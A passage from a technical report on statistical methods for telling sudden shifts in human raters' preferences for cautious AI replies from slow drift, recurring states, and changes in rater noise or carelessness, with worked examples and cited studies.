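That result is weaker than it sounds because the dataset includes only ten Bayern Munich matches per season. Detecting a lasting drop of this size would take eight or nine seasons on average, according to a standard approximation, so the monitoring, which lasted about twenty seasons, could easily have missed a slump of two or three years. Höhle reports the false-alarm rate but not the delay, and a company needs both to interpret "no change detected".

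Estimating the distribution before the change adds uncertainty. Another of Höhle's examples monitors the ages of chickenpox patients at one doctor's practice, with a nominal chance of a false alarm within 18 months of about 6%. When he repeated the calculation with estimates from simulated histories as long as the original, 24 months, 95% of the results fell between 1.3% and 7%. The company can run the same check on its 20 weeks of earlier data. Höhle's method is available in the R package surveillance. The function, documented in *CUSUM detector for time-varying categorical time series*, resets the statistic to zero after an alarm and continues monitoring.

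### States that come back

Some reactions to events fade. A news story about harmful AI advice might make raters favour caution for a month, and a similar story later in the year might have the same effect. Adams and MacKay assume that the parameters in different runs are independent, so their method has to estimate the 60% level again in the second episode and the 50% level again each time raters return to it.

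A regime-switching model, also called a hidden Markov model, allows the data to return to earlier levels. Each week belongs to one of a few hidden states, and each state has its own distribution for the data. The defining assumption is that the probability of each state next week depends only on the state this week (Song and Woźniak, 2020, *Markov Switching*). Hamilton (1989), in *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series*, applied such a model to postwar US output and found recurrent switches between positive and negative growth. He proposed using these switches as an objective way to define recessions.

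For the company, let the cautious share be 50% in a calm state and 60% in an alarmed one, with the transition matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.98 & 0.02 \\ 0.25 & 0.75 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first row gives the probabilities of staying calm and of becoming alarmed, and the second gives those of calming down and of staying alarmed. If the probability of staying in a state is $p$ each week, the probability of leaving is $1-p$, so the expected stay is $1/(1-p)$ weeks. On average, calm periods last 50 weeks and alarmed periods last four.

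The forward pass estimates the current state from the data so far. Writing $\xi_{i,t-1}$ for last week's probability of state $i$, $p_{ij}$ for the transition probabilities and $f_j(y_t)$ for the likelihood of this week's count in state $j$,

$$\xi_{j,t|t-1} = \sum_i p_{ij}\,\xi_{i,t-1}, \qquad \xi_{j,t} = \frac{\xi_{j,t|t-1}\,f_j(y_t)}{\sum_k \xi_{k,t|t-1}\,f_k(y_t)}.$$

The first formula predicts the state and the second corrects the prediction. After a long calm period, one week at 60% with independent answers raises the probability of the alarmed state from 2% to 98%. The run-length method gave 73% for the same week with the same prior probability of change. The difference arises entirely because the calculation here takes the second level as known in advance, which is realistic for a repeat episode but not for the first.

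The backward pass revises earlier weeks using later ones:

$$P(s_t = i \mid y_{1:T}) = \xi_{i,t}\sum_j p_{ij}\,\frac{P(s_{t+1}=j \mid y_{1:T})}{\xi_{j,t+1|t}}.$$

Suppose the figure for week 21 is 55%, which fits both states almost equally well. The forward pass gives the alarmed state a probability of 2%. If the figure for week 22 is then 60%, the backward pass raises the probability for week 21 to 42%, because alarmed weeks tend to be adjacent. A team deciding what to do in week 21 has only the 2% estimate, so a test of how well the model would have worked as an alarm must use the forward probabilities.

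A change-point model is a special case of a hidden Markov model. *Estimation and comparison of multiple change-point models* (Chib, 1998) restricts the transitions so that the state either stays the same or moves to the next in a fixed order and never returns. The probability of moving to the next state corresponds to the hazard rate. With two states, the restriction sets the bottom row of the transition matrix to 0 and 1.

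### When returning states help

Suppose the company has three four-week episodes of alarm in an otherwise calm year. A change-point model needs six changes and up to seven separate levels. It estimates each episode's share from 1,600 comparisons, with a standard error of 1.2 points. A two-state model pools all 4,800 comparisons from the three episodes, which reduces the standard error to 0.7 points. It can also estimate how long alarm usually lasts. If a week is known to be in the alarm state, the matrix above implies an expected share of about 53% four weeks later. A change-point model with a hazard rate of 1/50 would still forecast a share close to 60%, and a developer who relied on it might retrain a system for a reaction that was about to pass.

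These advantages depend on the levels recurring. If preferences settle at 55% after the first episode, a model with levels fixed at 50% and 60% has no state for them. A week at 55% is about equally likely under either state, so the probability of alarm depends almost entirely on the transition probabilities and falls to about 6% within a few months. A chart of the states would show a return to calm, even though the actual share stayed five points above its old level. Adding a third state or re-estimating the levels would fix this, but each added state needs enough weeks of data to estimate its level and transition probabilities.

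States can also recur for reasons unrelated to opinion. If two vendors' raters lean differently and work in alternate months, the data would show the same pattern as recurring alarm.

### One event and one switch

The company's original series has 20 weeks at 50%, then 20 at 60%. If we treat the states as known, 19 of the 20 observed transitions from the calm state lead back to it, so the estimated probability of staying calm is 0.95. All 19 observed transitions from the alarmed state lead back to it, so the estimated probability of staying alarmed is 1 and the expected stay is infinite. The shift is therefore permanent under the maximum-likelihood fit, but only because data collection stopped before any return to the calm state.

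A Bayesian analysis shows how little the data support this. With a uniform prior on the probability of staying alarmed, the posterior probability is 95% that it exceeds 0.86. A value of 0.86 would mean an expected stay of only about seven weeks, while a value of 1 would mean that the shift never reverses. The company can estimate the size of the jump to within a point or so, but it cannot learn from this series how long the change will last.

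Hamilton (2005), in *Regime-Switching Models*, argues that an analyst who has seen one switch should still treat it as random, since nobody could have predicted it with certainty. He also recommends allowing for a return in many cases, because financial crises end and governments can reverse their policies. Both arguments seem sound for preferences. But a model that allows for a return still needs an estimate of when it will happen, and after only one switch that estimate comes from the prior or from experience with similar events.

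Having few switches also limits how much event records can help. Hamilton notes that transition probabilities can depend on outside variables, so the company's model could let news coverage raise the chance of entering the alarmed state. He adds that these effects are hard to estimate from few transitions, and most applications keep the probabilities constant. With one news story and one switch, an unrestricted fit would push the estimated effect of news towards infinity.

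The usual chi-squared distribution for a likelihood-ratio test does not apply when testing for a second state, because if there is only one state, the transition probabilities have no true values for the estimates to converge to. Hamilton lists specialised tests, Bayesian comparisons and comparisons of forecasting accuracy as alternatives. The company could also simulate many series with a constant share and fit the one-state and two-state models to each, to see how large a likelihood ratio chance alone produces.

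### Few applications to preference data

Few published studies apply these methods to people's preferences. Li and colleagues wrote in 2022 that little was known about change points in pairwise comparisons. The only online study they named was Höhle's, which they described as numerical work without theoretical guarantees. Election forecasters often use the term "hidden Markov model", but Tierney and Volfovsky use it for a random walk in support for a candidate, with no distinct states.

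The closest application of hidden states to an external shock is *Modeling and Forecasting the Evolution of Preferences over Time* (2017), which analyses a panel of commuters in Santiago, Chile, before and after Transantiago, a major redesign of the city's public transport. In its hidden Markov model, each person belongs to a hidden class with its own preferences among ways of travelling, and can change class between survey waves. People were more likely to stay in their class than to leave it, although many changed. In simulations of two new policies, a model fitted only to data from after the redesign predicted larger changes in travel than the hidden Markov model did. The paper attributes this to habits formed before the redesign, which the single-period model could not represent.

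Because this design gives each rater a separate state, it can distinguish changes that look the same in the company's weekly totals. A share of 60% could mean that everyone became slightly more cautious or that a quarter of the raters switched from a 50% preference for caution to 90%. Repeated answers from the same raters can separate these two cases.

Recent work on AI systems that learn from feedback accounts for changing preferences, but mostly with simpler methods. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) uses continuous numerical feedback from people watching an agent act, whose standards drift as they watch. It compares pieces of behaviour only within the same five-second window, assuming that standards stay roughly constant for that long, and ignores feedback differences smaller than 5% of the range. This avoids much of the harm from drift without estimating when standards changed.

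In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026), a language model checks each piece of feedback for phrases, such as "used to like", that indicate a change in an earlier preference. This can detect a change from a single message, which no statistical detector could do. But it depends on users saying that their preferences have changed, which a rater does not do by clicking on one of two replies.

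*PREFER* (2026), a system for summarising product reviews, learns which aspects of a product a user cares about. In a test with a simulated user whose interest moved steadily from one aspect to another, both versions of the system adapted after a lag, but the version that selected review evidence partly at random recovered better. The paper suggests that random selection kept the system from getting stuck on its early choices. The company could face a similar problem if it used its current estimates to decide which replies to show. If it stopped showing direct replies because raters had come to prefer cautious ones, it would collect no comparisons involving direct replies, so neither a CUSUM nor a regime-switching model could detect a return to the earlier preference.

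## Telling a sudden shift from slow drift

Suppose the cautious share had climbed in a straight line from 50% in week 1 to 60% in week 40. A change-point method that assumes constant scores between breaks would almost always report a break in this series too.

The best single step splits the series in the middle, where the average share goes from 52.4% in the first half to 57.6% in the second. Each half covers half the range of the whole line and so has a quarter of its variance, which means that the step captures the other three quarters. Both averages lie 2.56 points from the overall share of 55%, so twice the log-likelihood improves by about

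$$\frac{16{,}000 \times 0.0256^2}{0.55 \times 0.45} \approx 42.$$

On this scale, the Schwarz criterion adds a penalty of $\ln 16{,}000 = 9.7$ for each extra parameter. A break adds two parameters, a new level and a date, so the total penalty is 19.4, which is too small to stop the method from wrongly accepting the break. Sampling noise would prevent this mistake in only about 2% of such series.

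A straight line improves the fit by 57 and adds only one parameter, but a method that considers only steps cannot fit one. Collecting more data makes the problem worse, because with 4,000 comparisons a week the best partition of the same ramp typically has four segments, and all three breaks are false.

*Distinguishing trends and shifts from memory in climate data* (Beaulieu and Killick, 2018) reports that a popular method for finding shifts in the mean typically turns a trend into a "staircase" of abrupt changes. *changepointGA* (2024), a paper on change-point software, gives an example using temperatures at Atlanta airport. A model with a constant mean in each segment placed breaks in 1918, 1960 and 1983. When each segment could have its own trend, the best fit had a single break, in 1959, and a better score on the Schwarz criterion.

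The false break in a steady ramp also tends to fall in the middle of the record, so a team that collects equal amounts of data before and after an event will tend to find one near the event's date. Plotting the fit for every possible break date helps to tell a ramp from a jump, because a ramp produces a broad hump and a jump produces a sharp peak. On the ramp, moving the break four weeks earlier reduces the improvement in fit by less than 2. If the series had really jumped by 5.1 points, the same move would reduce it by about 14.

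### The cost of a weekly step

Methods that allow both drift and breaks differ mainly in how heavily they penalise a one-week movement of a given size. The table compares four penalties for the company's ten-point rise, a total of 0.405 in log-odds. All four are on the scale of twice the log-likelihood and use 0.02 as the scale of a weekly step.

| Penalty on each weekly step | Rise in one week | Rise in 10 equal steps | Rise in 39 equal steps |
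|---|---|---|---|
| Squared (normal random walk) | 410 | 41 | 11 |
| Absolute value (fused lasso) | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Squared, capped at 7.4 (random walk with breaks) | 7.4 | 41 | 11 |
| Logarithmic (Cauchy random walk) | 12 | 33 | 19 |

The random-walk filter blurs a jump because it penalizes the square of each step, so a rise spread evenly over ten weeks incurs a tenth of the penalty of the same rise in one week. The simplest remedy is to draw the steps from a heavy-tailed distribution, such as the Cauchy. A model with Cauchy steps can place the whole jump in week 21 and barely move in the other weeks.

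Heavy tails also make the model favour jumps when the evidence is weak. The Cauchy penalty is about 7 higher for a 39-week ramp than for a single jump. On the company's ramp, the line fits better than the step by 14, which outweighs the extra penalty. With half as many comparisons, that advantage would fall to about 7 and roughly cancel the extra penalty.

This kind of model estimates a step for every week, and no step is exactly zero, so it does not sort weeks into those with a break and those without. The company could instead report how much of the total rise happened in the week of the event, with an uncertainty interval.

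### A random walk with breaks

Romano, Rigaill and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Abrupt Changes in the Presence of Local Fluctuations and Autocorrelated Noise*, add breaks to the random walk explicitly. In their model, the observation is a hidden level plus noise, and the level changes by

$$\mu_t = \mu_{t-1} + \eta_t + \delta_t,$$

where $\eta_t$ is a small normal step with variance $q$ and $\delta_t$ is zero except at a few breaks. The noise can be autocorrelated, meaning that each week's error resembles the previous week's, as it would if the same group of raters worked for several weeks and then left.

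Fitting the model means minimising the misfit to the data plus, for each week,

$$\min\left\{\frac{(\mu_t-\mu_{t-1})^2}{q},\ \beta\right\}.$$

A small movement adds its square to the objective, as in the random walk, and a large one adds the fixed penalty $\beta$ of a break. The usual dynamic programming does not work here because the noise links the segments on either side of a break. The DeCAFS algorithm instead tracks the lowest value of the objective for every possible current level. It finds the exact minimum and takes a fraction of a second for about 4,000 observations.

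Allowing for drift reduces the power to detect a jump. With the earlier random-walk variance of 0.0004 and a weekly sampling variance $r$ of 0.01, the standard error of a jump in the middle of the company's series is

$$\sqrt[4]{q^2 + 4qr} = 0.063.$$

The ten-point jump is 6.4 standard errors, compared with 12.8 if the analyst could assume a constant level on each side. A longer record would hardly help. Romano and colleagues show that the information about a break has an upper limit when the level follows a random walk, because data from weeks far from the break add little information about the level just before or after it.

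The result depends on $q$, which maximum likelihood would overestimate by treating the jump as drift. Romano and colleagues avoid this by taking differences between observations $k$ periods apart and measuring their spread around the median, a measure that a few jumps barely affect. Their simulations use gaps of up to 15 periods. In a 40-week series with a jump in the middle, 15 of the 25 differences between observations 15 weeks apart span the jump, so the company should use shorter gaps.

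The median causes a different problem on a steady ramp. Every difference contains the same rise, so the median removes it and the estimate of $q$ comes out near zero. DeCAFS would then assume constant levels and probably report the same false break as before. Setting $q$ to 0.0004 by hand reduces the apparent jump in the middle of the ramp to about 1.6 standard errors. The default penalty for 40 weeks, $2\ln 40 = 7.4$, accepts any jump above 2.7 standard errors, so noise could still produce a false break at some date. A penalty of 16 raises the threshold to four standard errors, which makes a false break much rarer and would still catch the real jump about 99% of the time. Romano and colleagues recommend trying a range of penalties.

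Their simulations show the same weakness with slow drift. When the level followed a slow wave with no breaks, the fitted model left out the random walk in about half the runs and treated the wave as autocorrelated noise, which led to more false breaks. They suggest ruling out autocorrelation if the analyst knows the noise is independent. When the wavy series had real breaks, DeCAFS was more accurate than a method that modelled autocorrelation but not drift. All the methods got worse quickly as the random-walk variance increased.

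Raising the penalty of an ordinary change-point method worked surprisingly well in the simulations with autocorrelated noise and no drift, unless the correlation between neighbouring observations was above 0.5. For the company's ramp, the earlier correction for correlated answers would raise the penalty from 19.4 to 56 and hide most of the false breaks. The false breaks would return with enough additional raters, because the analyst would still be fitting steps to a straight line.

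### False staircases

The fused lasso penalises the absolute size of each weekly step. This makes the minimisation fast, but as the table shows, one large step receives the same penalty as many small steps in the same direction with the same total. A single break therefore scores better than several only if it fits the data better.

A related method, trend filtering, penalises changes in slope and fits connected straight lines. Rojas and Wahlberg (2014), in *How to Monitor and Mitigate Stair-Casing in L1 Trend Filtering*, explain when trend filtering and the fused lasso produce false breaks. In the fused lasso, the running total of the differences between the fitted curve and the data must stay between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. The curve can step up only when the total touches one limit, and down only when it touches the other.

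Between a fall and the rise that follows it, the total crosses from one limit to the other, and noise rarely makes it touch a limit on the way. Between two rises, it starts and finishes at the same limit and stays close to it throughout, so noise can easily make it touch that limit again and create a false step. Raising $\lambda$ does not solve this, because the total still starts and finishes at the same limit.

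Suppose one news story raises the company's cautious share from 50% to 55%, and a second raises it to 60%. The fused lasso may report a false third change between these two. It does even worse on a slow ramp, because all the movement is in one direction.

The running total also helps to identify false steps. *On change point detection using the fused lasso method* (2014) notes that the total stays near a limit throughout a staircase, but reaches the limit only around the break when a change is genuine and isolated. Rojas and Wahlberg propose keeping the first and last breaks, which are reliable in long series, then refitting using only the data between them, and repeating. In an example with 10,000 observations, the original fit had a false change of slope between two real ones, and refitting removed it. The method assumes that the true curve consists of a few segments, so it would not help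 if opinion drifted continuously.

### Searching for breaks in a fitted trend

In *Drift vs Shift*, Wu, Ryan and Matteson (2022) use a three-step "decoupled" method that estimates the trend and searches for breaks separately.

1. Fit a flexible state-space model. The weekly step has variance $\tau^2\gamma_t^2$, where $\tau$ keeps most steps small and $\gamma_t$ allows an occasional large one. This is called a shrinkage prior, and it has much the same effect as heavy tails. The result is a large set of plausible curves, drawn from the posterior distribution.
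2. Approximate the average of those curves, rather than the raw data, with a curve that has only a few breaks. The penalty is the absolute size of each step divided by the size of the step in the average curve. If the average curve rises by 0.3 in week 21 and by 0.003 in another week, a given movement costs 100 times as much in the other week.
3. Choose the number of breaks. For each candidate set of dates, fit constant levels between the breaks to every plausible curve and calculate the share of its variation that they capture. Accept the smallest number of breaks for which the upper end of the 90% interval for this share exceeds 0.9.

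The fused lasso tends to report too many changes, and dividing by the size of the step is meant to correct this. In a related regression test with two large changes, a method with an unadjusted absolute-value penalty found both, but only 13% of the changes it reported were real.

The main simulations had 200 observations and one change in the middle, its size measured in standard deviations of the noise. Wu and colleagues compared methods by F1 score, which combines the proportion of reported changes that are real with the proportion of real changes found. A perfect score is 1. PELT is the exact search described earlier, and R-FPOP is a similar search that limits the influence of outliers.

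| Noise | Size of change | Decoupled method | PELT | R-FPOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | 0.80 | 0.84 | – |
| Normal | 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.33 | – |
| Extreme outliers | 2 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| Extreme outliers | 1 | 0.63 | 0.08 | 0.44 |
| Changing variance | 2 | 0.89 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| Changing variance | 1 | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.44 |

The shrinkage prior is essential, because using an ordinary random walk in the first step instead lowered the score for the easiest change in normal noise from 0.80 to 0.29. The method's advantage comes from handling difficult noise, but weekly shares based on 400 comparisons rarely contain extreme outliers. Their variance changes if the number of comparisons or raters varies, but the company can calculate most of that change from its records.

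In all these tests, the true level was constant before and after the change. Despite the paper's title, none of the tests measured how often the method reports a break when there is only drift, and the third step suggests it often would. One break captures 75% of the variation in a straight ramp, two capture 89% and three capture 94%. A threshold of 0.9 would therefore probably produce two or three false breaks, however much data the company had.

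The version that looks for changes in slope avoids this because it can fit a steady drift with a straight line and no breaks. Wu and colleagues used it on global land temperatures from 1880 to 2018 and found a single change around 1963, after which warming was faster. An abrupt jump appears as two opposite changes in slope close together. The company could run both versions and treat a break as credible only if it appears in both.

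In a later version of the paper, Wu and colleagues note that the final curve's uncertainty band is narrow because of the penalty. The band is calculated for fixed break dates, so it leaves out the uncertainty about whether the breaks exist.

### Comparing four curves

A more direct approach is to fit the rival explanations and compare them. Beaulieu and Killick fit eight models to each series: a constant mean or a trend, with or without breaks, and with or without autocorrelation. They choose the model with the lowest Akaike information criterion, which is minus twice the log-likelihood plus 2 for each parameter. A model that scores within 2 of the best has substantial support, and one that scores more than 10 above it has essentially none. When applied to global temperatures, the method did not detect a change in trend corresponding to the much-discussed slowdown in warming around 2000.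 The data were consistent with steady warming since the 1960s or 1970s.

When a break occurs in their trend models, the slope changes along with the level. To isolate a jump on top of continuing drift, the company needs a model with one slope throughout. Four curves for the log-odds in week $t$ are enough to start with:

- constant: $a$
- ramp: $a + bt$
- step: $a + c\,s_t$
- ramp plus step: $a + bt + c\,s_t$

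Here $s_t$ is 0 before the event and 1 from then on. The company should fit each curve to three quarters of the weeks, use it to predict the rest, and repeat with a different quarter left out until it has predicted every week once. It should leave out whole weeks, to keep correlated answers together, and spread the omitted weeks through the series. Predicting only the last ten weeks would test whether the drift continues, and the ramp would predict badly if the drift had levelled off, even if there had been no jump. If the date of the step is unknown, the company has to repeat the search for it each time without the omitted weeks.

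The table shows roughly how much each curve should lose from having the wrong shape, measured in twice the log-likelihood and assuming independent answers. Each estimated parameter adds about 1.3 to this loss.

| True curve | Constant | Ramp | Step | Ramp plus step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp of 10 points | 57 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Step of 10 points | 162 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Ramp of 5 points plus step of 5 | 96 | 10 | 3.5 | 0 |

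A pure step and a pure drift are easy to tell apart, but a mixture of the two is harder to identify. The step-only model loses only 3.5 and gains 1.3 for having one fewer parameter, so it will often score best by chance. It would then estimate the jump at 7.6 points instead of 5, because it attributes half of the drift to the event. The company should report the step size from the ramp-plus-step model even when the simpler model scores slightly better. The standard error in the larger model is twice as high, 1.6 points instead of 0.8, because the ramp and the step are so similar.

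Real drift may not be linear. If it is steeper in the middle, the ramp-plus-step model will fit some of the curvature as a jump. Replacing the ramp with a random walk guards against this.

Also, the model that does best in the comparison isn't necessarily true. *Changepoint Detection* (2021) makes this point about the Central England Temperature series, the longest public record of surface temperature. It also warns that breaks look much like "long memory", in which the influence of past values fades very slowly. The paper compares the two explanations and favors breaks in the trend, but notes that this takes a long record. Forty weeks of ratings would not be enough to make that comparison.

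### How fast a change has to be

The hardest rival to a step is a short, steep ramp, with constant shares before and after it. The two curves differ only during the rise, so only comparisons made then can separate them. If the share rises by $R$ in a straight line while raters make $N$ comparisons, the expected difference in twice the log-likelihood is about

$$\frac{N R^2}{12\,p(1-p)}.$$

Reaching a difference of 10, a likelihood ratio of about 150 to 1, takes roughly 3,000 comparisons for a ten-point rise. At 400 comparisons a week, the company could therefore distinguish a step from a gradual rise lasting more than seven weeks, but not reliably from a shorter one. A five-point rise would need four times as many comparisons, so it would have to last about 30 weeks. If answers are correlated as in the earlier example, with 20 new raters each week, even the ten-point rise would have to last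 about 21 weeks.

Adding quiet weeks at either end of the record only helps to estimate the levels before and after the change. Extra comparisons are most valuable if they are collected as soon as a major event happens. With 2,000 comparisons a week, and enough additional raters to keep the answers nearly independent, the company could distinguish a step from a rise lasting a week and a half.

The timestamps must also be fine enough to show a gradual change. If opinion takes three weeks to move but the company has only monthly totals, the data can look exactly like a jump between two months. Even the model of Romano and colleagues cannot separate the random walk from the jump at a break, because the data show only their sum. By convention, the model assigns all the movement at the break to the jump.

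Whether a change counts as a shift or fast drift depends on the time scale. A three-week rise is abrupt for a developer who retrains a model once a year and gradual for one who updates it daily. The company can avoid this ambiguity by estimating how long the rise lasted. If the true change were a jump in week 21, the company could typically rule out any rise longer than about three weeks with independent answers, or about eight weeks with correlated ones.

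## Telling a shift from a change in rater noise

Even if the cautious share rose in a single step, the raters may have changed how carefully they answer instead of what they prefer. Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, give each rater a quality $q$. With probability $q$ the rater makes an informed choice according to the Bradley-Terry model, and otherwise the rater flips a fair coin. If careful answers would give a share of $p$, the observed share is

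$$q\,p + (1-q)\tfrac{1}{2}.$$

If raters answer 20% of comparisons by coin flip, an 80% preference appears as 74% and a 20% preference appears as 26%. A 50% preference stays at 50% however often raters guess, so more guessing cannot explain the company's rise to 60%. Lower sensitivity cannot explain it either, because sensitivity multiplies the log-odds, which are zero at 50%.

This argument applies to a single pair, but not to a weekly total, which averages over many questions. Suppose raters pick the cautious reply 90% of the time on medical questions and 10% of the time on cooking questions, with equal numbers of each. If half of the cooking answers become coin flips, the cautious share on cooking questions rises to 30% and the total rises from 50% to 60%. The company therefore has to look at each pair separately.

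### Log-odds before and after the event

Suppose the company has five anchor pairs, each with a cautious and a direct reply to a different question, and raters judge all five before and after the event. The analyst plots each pair's log-odds after the event against its log-odds before. If nothing changed, the points lie on the diagonal, apart from sampling error. The table converts the log-odds back to shares and shows how three kinds of change would move them.

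| Cautious share before | After, with 20% coin flips | After, with sensitivity reduced to 0.8 | After, with a shift of 0.405 towards caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| 80% | 74% | 75% | 86% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| 45% | 46% | 46% | 55% |
| 20% | 26% | 25% | 27% |

Reduced sensitivity puts the points on a straight line through the origin with a slope of 0.8. Coin flips bend the line for lopsided pairs because no share can exceed 90%. The shift gives a line parallel to the diagonal and 0.405 above it. A real shift may affect some pairs more than others, which would scatter the points.

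One pair is not enough, since the rise from 20% to 26% or 27% in the last row fits all three explanations. The 80% pair is more informative because noise lowers its percentage and the shift raises it. The shift also reverses the preference in the 45% pair, which neither kind of noise can do.

Consumer choice researchers have long used this comparison. Hensher, Louviere and Swait (1999), in *Conjoint Preference Elicitation Methods in the Broader Context of Random Utility Theory*, explain that an analyst cannot estimate sensitivity, which they call scale, from one dataset alone, but can estimate the ratio of the scales of two datasets. They advise ruling out a pure difference in noise before concluding that preferences differ. *Discrete choice experiment to investigate preferences for psychological intervention in cardiac rehabilitation* uses a plot of this kind, named after Swait and Louviere,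 to compare groups of respondents.

The matching test compares two models. In the first, every pair has its own log-odds in each period. In the second, the later log-odds are all the same multiple of the earlier ones. If the second model fits about as well, a change in noise is enough to explain the data, and the analyst can then test whether the multiple differs from 1. With 200 comparisons of each of the five pairs before the event and 200 after it, twice the log-likelihood for the company's shift should be about 14 lower under a model that allows only a change in sensitivity than under the correct model. Collecting that many comparisons would take 50 anchor comparisons a week, an eighth of the company's data.

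The analyst should estimate the multiple by maximum likelihood, using the data from both periods. An ordinary regression line through the plot would be too flat because the earlier log-odds contain sampling error. If the pairs' true log-odds have a standard deviation of 0.5 and each pair has 50 comparisons before the event, the expected slope is about 0.75 even when nothing has changed.

The second step, testing for different noise levels, can't be done when preferences differ. *Incorporating end-users’ voices into the development of an implant for HIV prevention* found different preferences in South Africa and Zimbabwe (a chi-squared statistic of 44.47), so the study could not run this test and modelled the countries separately. Anchor pairs with an obvious winner reduce this problem because the noise ratio can be estimated from them and the shift from the caution pairs.

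Noise can change in opposite directions in different groups. In *Measuring preferences for analgesic treatment for cancer pain*, patients completed the same choice task twice, three months apart. The estimated scale factor rose from 0.4 to 2.5 for White patients and fell from 2.5 to 0.3 for African-American patients. According to the paper, these differences, if significant, imply that White patients' choices became less random and African-American patients' choices became more random. Pooling the groups could have hidden both changes.

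The same reasoning applies to public data. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) note in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* that the stronger model's share of decisive votes on Chatbot Arena stayed flat in 2024, whereas growing inattention among voters would have pushed it towards one half.

### Carelessness that favours caution

Some careless raters always click on the left instead of choosing at random, which can produce the company's jump if the cautious reply is always there. If placement is random and a fifth of answers come from such raters, the cautious reply's overall share stays at 50%, but its share is 60% when it is on the left and 40% when it is on the right. A gap like this that appears after the event is a sign of carelessness.

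Random placement does not correct for raters who choose by a feature of the reply itself, such as its length. Suppose cautious replies are usually longer, and a fifth of the answers come from raters who pick the longer reply without reading either. The cautious share then rises from 50% to 60%, wherever the replies appear. The company can check for this with anchor pairs in which the cautious reply is shorter. Careless answers would lower the cautious share in those pairs from 50% to 40%, while a real shift toward caution would raise it.

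Carelessness may also be concentrated in raters who lean one way. If half the raters pick caution 70% of the time and the other half 30%, the overall rate is 50%. If everyone in the second half starts guessing, their rate rises to 50% and the overall rate rises to 60%, although nobody has come to prefer caution. Separate plots for the two groups reveal this, because the first group's points stay on the diagonal and the second group's move to zero. The analyst should sort the raters using one part of the earlier data and plot the other part. Otherwise, some raters will land in the low group by chance and appear to move towards caution afterwards.

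### Reliability that varies over time

Aczel and colleagues give each rater one quality level for the whole dataset, so their model cannot represent a rater who becomes careless halfway through. *A Probabilistic Framework to Learn from Multiple Annotators with Time-Varying Accuracy* (Donmez, Carbonell and Schneider, 2010) presents an early model that can. It tracks each annotator's accuracy with a particle filter, which keeps many weighted guesses about the current accuracy and gives more weight to those that agree with new data. The method also uses these estimates to choose whom to ask next. Donmez and colleagues report that the filter tracked accuracy quite well without known right answers, and that their method beat a majority vote of all annotators.

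Jung, Park and Lease (2014), in *Predicting Next Label Quality*, object that this work relied entirely on simulation and assumed that reliability follows a random walk. They use a more general model,

$$x_t = c + \phi\,x_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t, \qquad P(\text{answer } t \text{ is correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x_t}}.$$

When $\phi$ is between −1 and 1, reliability returns to a long-run level of $c/(1-\phi)$. With $c = 0.1$ and $\phi = 0.9$, this level is 1, or 73% accuracy, and half the effect of a lapse disappears within about seven answers. A random walk has no such level, so under that model a rater's expected reliability stays low after a bad hour. Jung and colleagues fitted their model to 63 crowd workers who judged the relevance of web pages to a search. The model was better than each worker's accuracy to date at predicting whether the next answer would be correct.

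Later methods also let reliability change as answers arrive, including *Dynamic Bayesian Combination of Multiple Imperfect Classifiers* (2012) and *A Light-weight, Effective and Efficient Model for Label Aggregation in Crowdsourcing* (2022), which updates each worker's quality after every task. *A Streaming Algorithm for Crowdsourced Data Classification* (2016) lists reasons for such changes: workers learn, their knowledge goes out of date, the kind of data changes, and new workers replace old ones. The last is turnover, which a model can mistake for a change in reliability.

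### Decline within a session

In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) looked for changing reliability in a public dataset of image labels. Each of 2,571 crowd workers sorted 200 images into ten categories, with 10 attention checks mixed in. Mou and colleagues compared each worker's accuracy on the first 100 images with that on the last 100, and found 18 workers whose accuracy fell by more than ten points. Other workers remained accurate on the same images, so harder images did not cause the drops.

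The workers' accuracy fell in different ways. One worker was almost perfect for about 120 images and then got much worse. Another dropped to about 15% accuracy for around 20 images and then recovered. A third declined more gradually in the second half before partly recovering.

The 18 workers with such large falls make up only 0.7% of the total, though roughly one would show a fall of this size by chance if every worker's accuracy had stayed at the 94.9% average. If 0.7% of the company's raters started always choosing the cautious reply, the share would rise by only a third of a percentage point. But comparing two long replies is probably more tiring than labelling a small image, and poor working conditions could affect many raters at once. Mou and colleagues also cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the proportion of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 83% in the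 early morning to 72% in the late morning.

Attention checks caught only nine of the 18 workers. Checks are even weaker for comparisons, because a guess between two replies is right half the time. Suppose the company requires 8 correct checks out of 10, and a rater answers the first five correctly, then stops reading and guesses. The rater passes if at least three of the last five guesses are right, which has a probability of one half. The company should therefore pool check results over many raters and weeks to measure noise, as well as using them to exclude individuals.

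The company should also record each answer's position in the session. *Exploring the importance of controlling heteroskedasticity and heterogeneity in health valuation* uses a choice model in which sensitivity is an exponential function of the task's type and place in the sequence. The company could add a term for the period after the event and test whether sensitivity changed in that period. A simpler check uses only the first ten answers in each session. If the cautious share also jumps by ten points in those answers, fatigue late in the session did not cause the jump.

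### When no answer is right

The workers in these studies did tasks that had correct answers. Without known answers, a model of preference data can estimate a rater's reliability only from the rater's agreement with other raters or with their own earlier choices. A real change of opinion reduces both kinds of agreement.

Suppose raters favour caution in 80% of choices on every pair, until the event makes a quarter of them reverse their preferences and favour it only 20% of the time. The overall share falls to 65%. A model with fixed scores and a rater quality between 0 and 1 would set these raters' quality to zero and keep the scores close to their old values. Xie and colleagues point out that models of this type give less weight to raters who seem unreliable, which is useful when the raters are guessing. Here, that weighting would exclude the choices of the raters whose preferences changed.

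Repeating a pair within the same week gives a better measure of noise, since preferences have little time to change. The second showing should swap the sides, so that a rater who always clicks on the left contradicts themselves. It should also come late enough that raters do not remember their first answer. If each rater has a firm preference on every question but guesses 20% of the time, the two answers agree when neither is a guess (64% of cases) and half the time otherwise, or 82% overall. Real raters will agree less often because they are torn on some questions, so the change in agreement matters more than its level.

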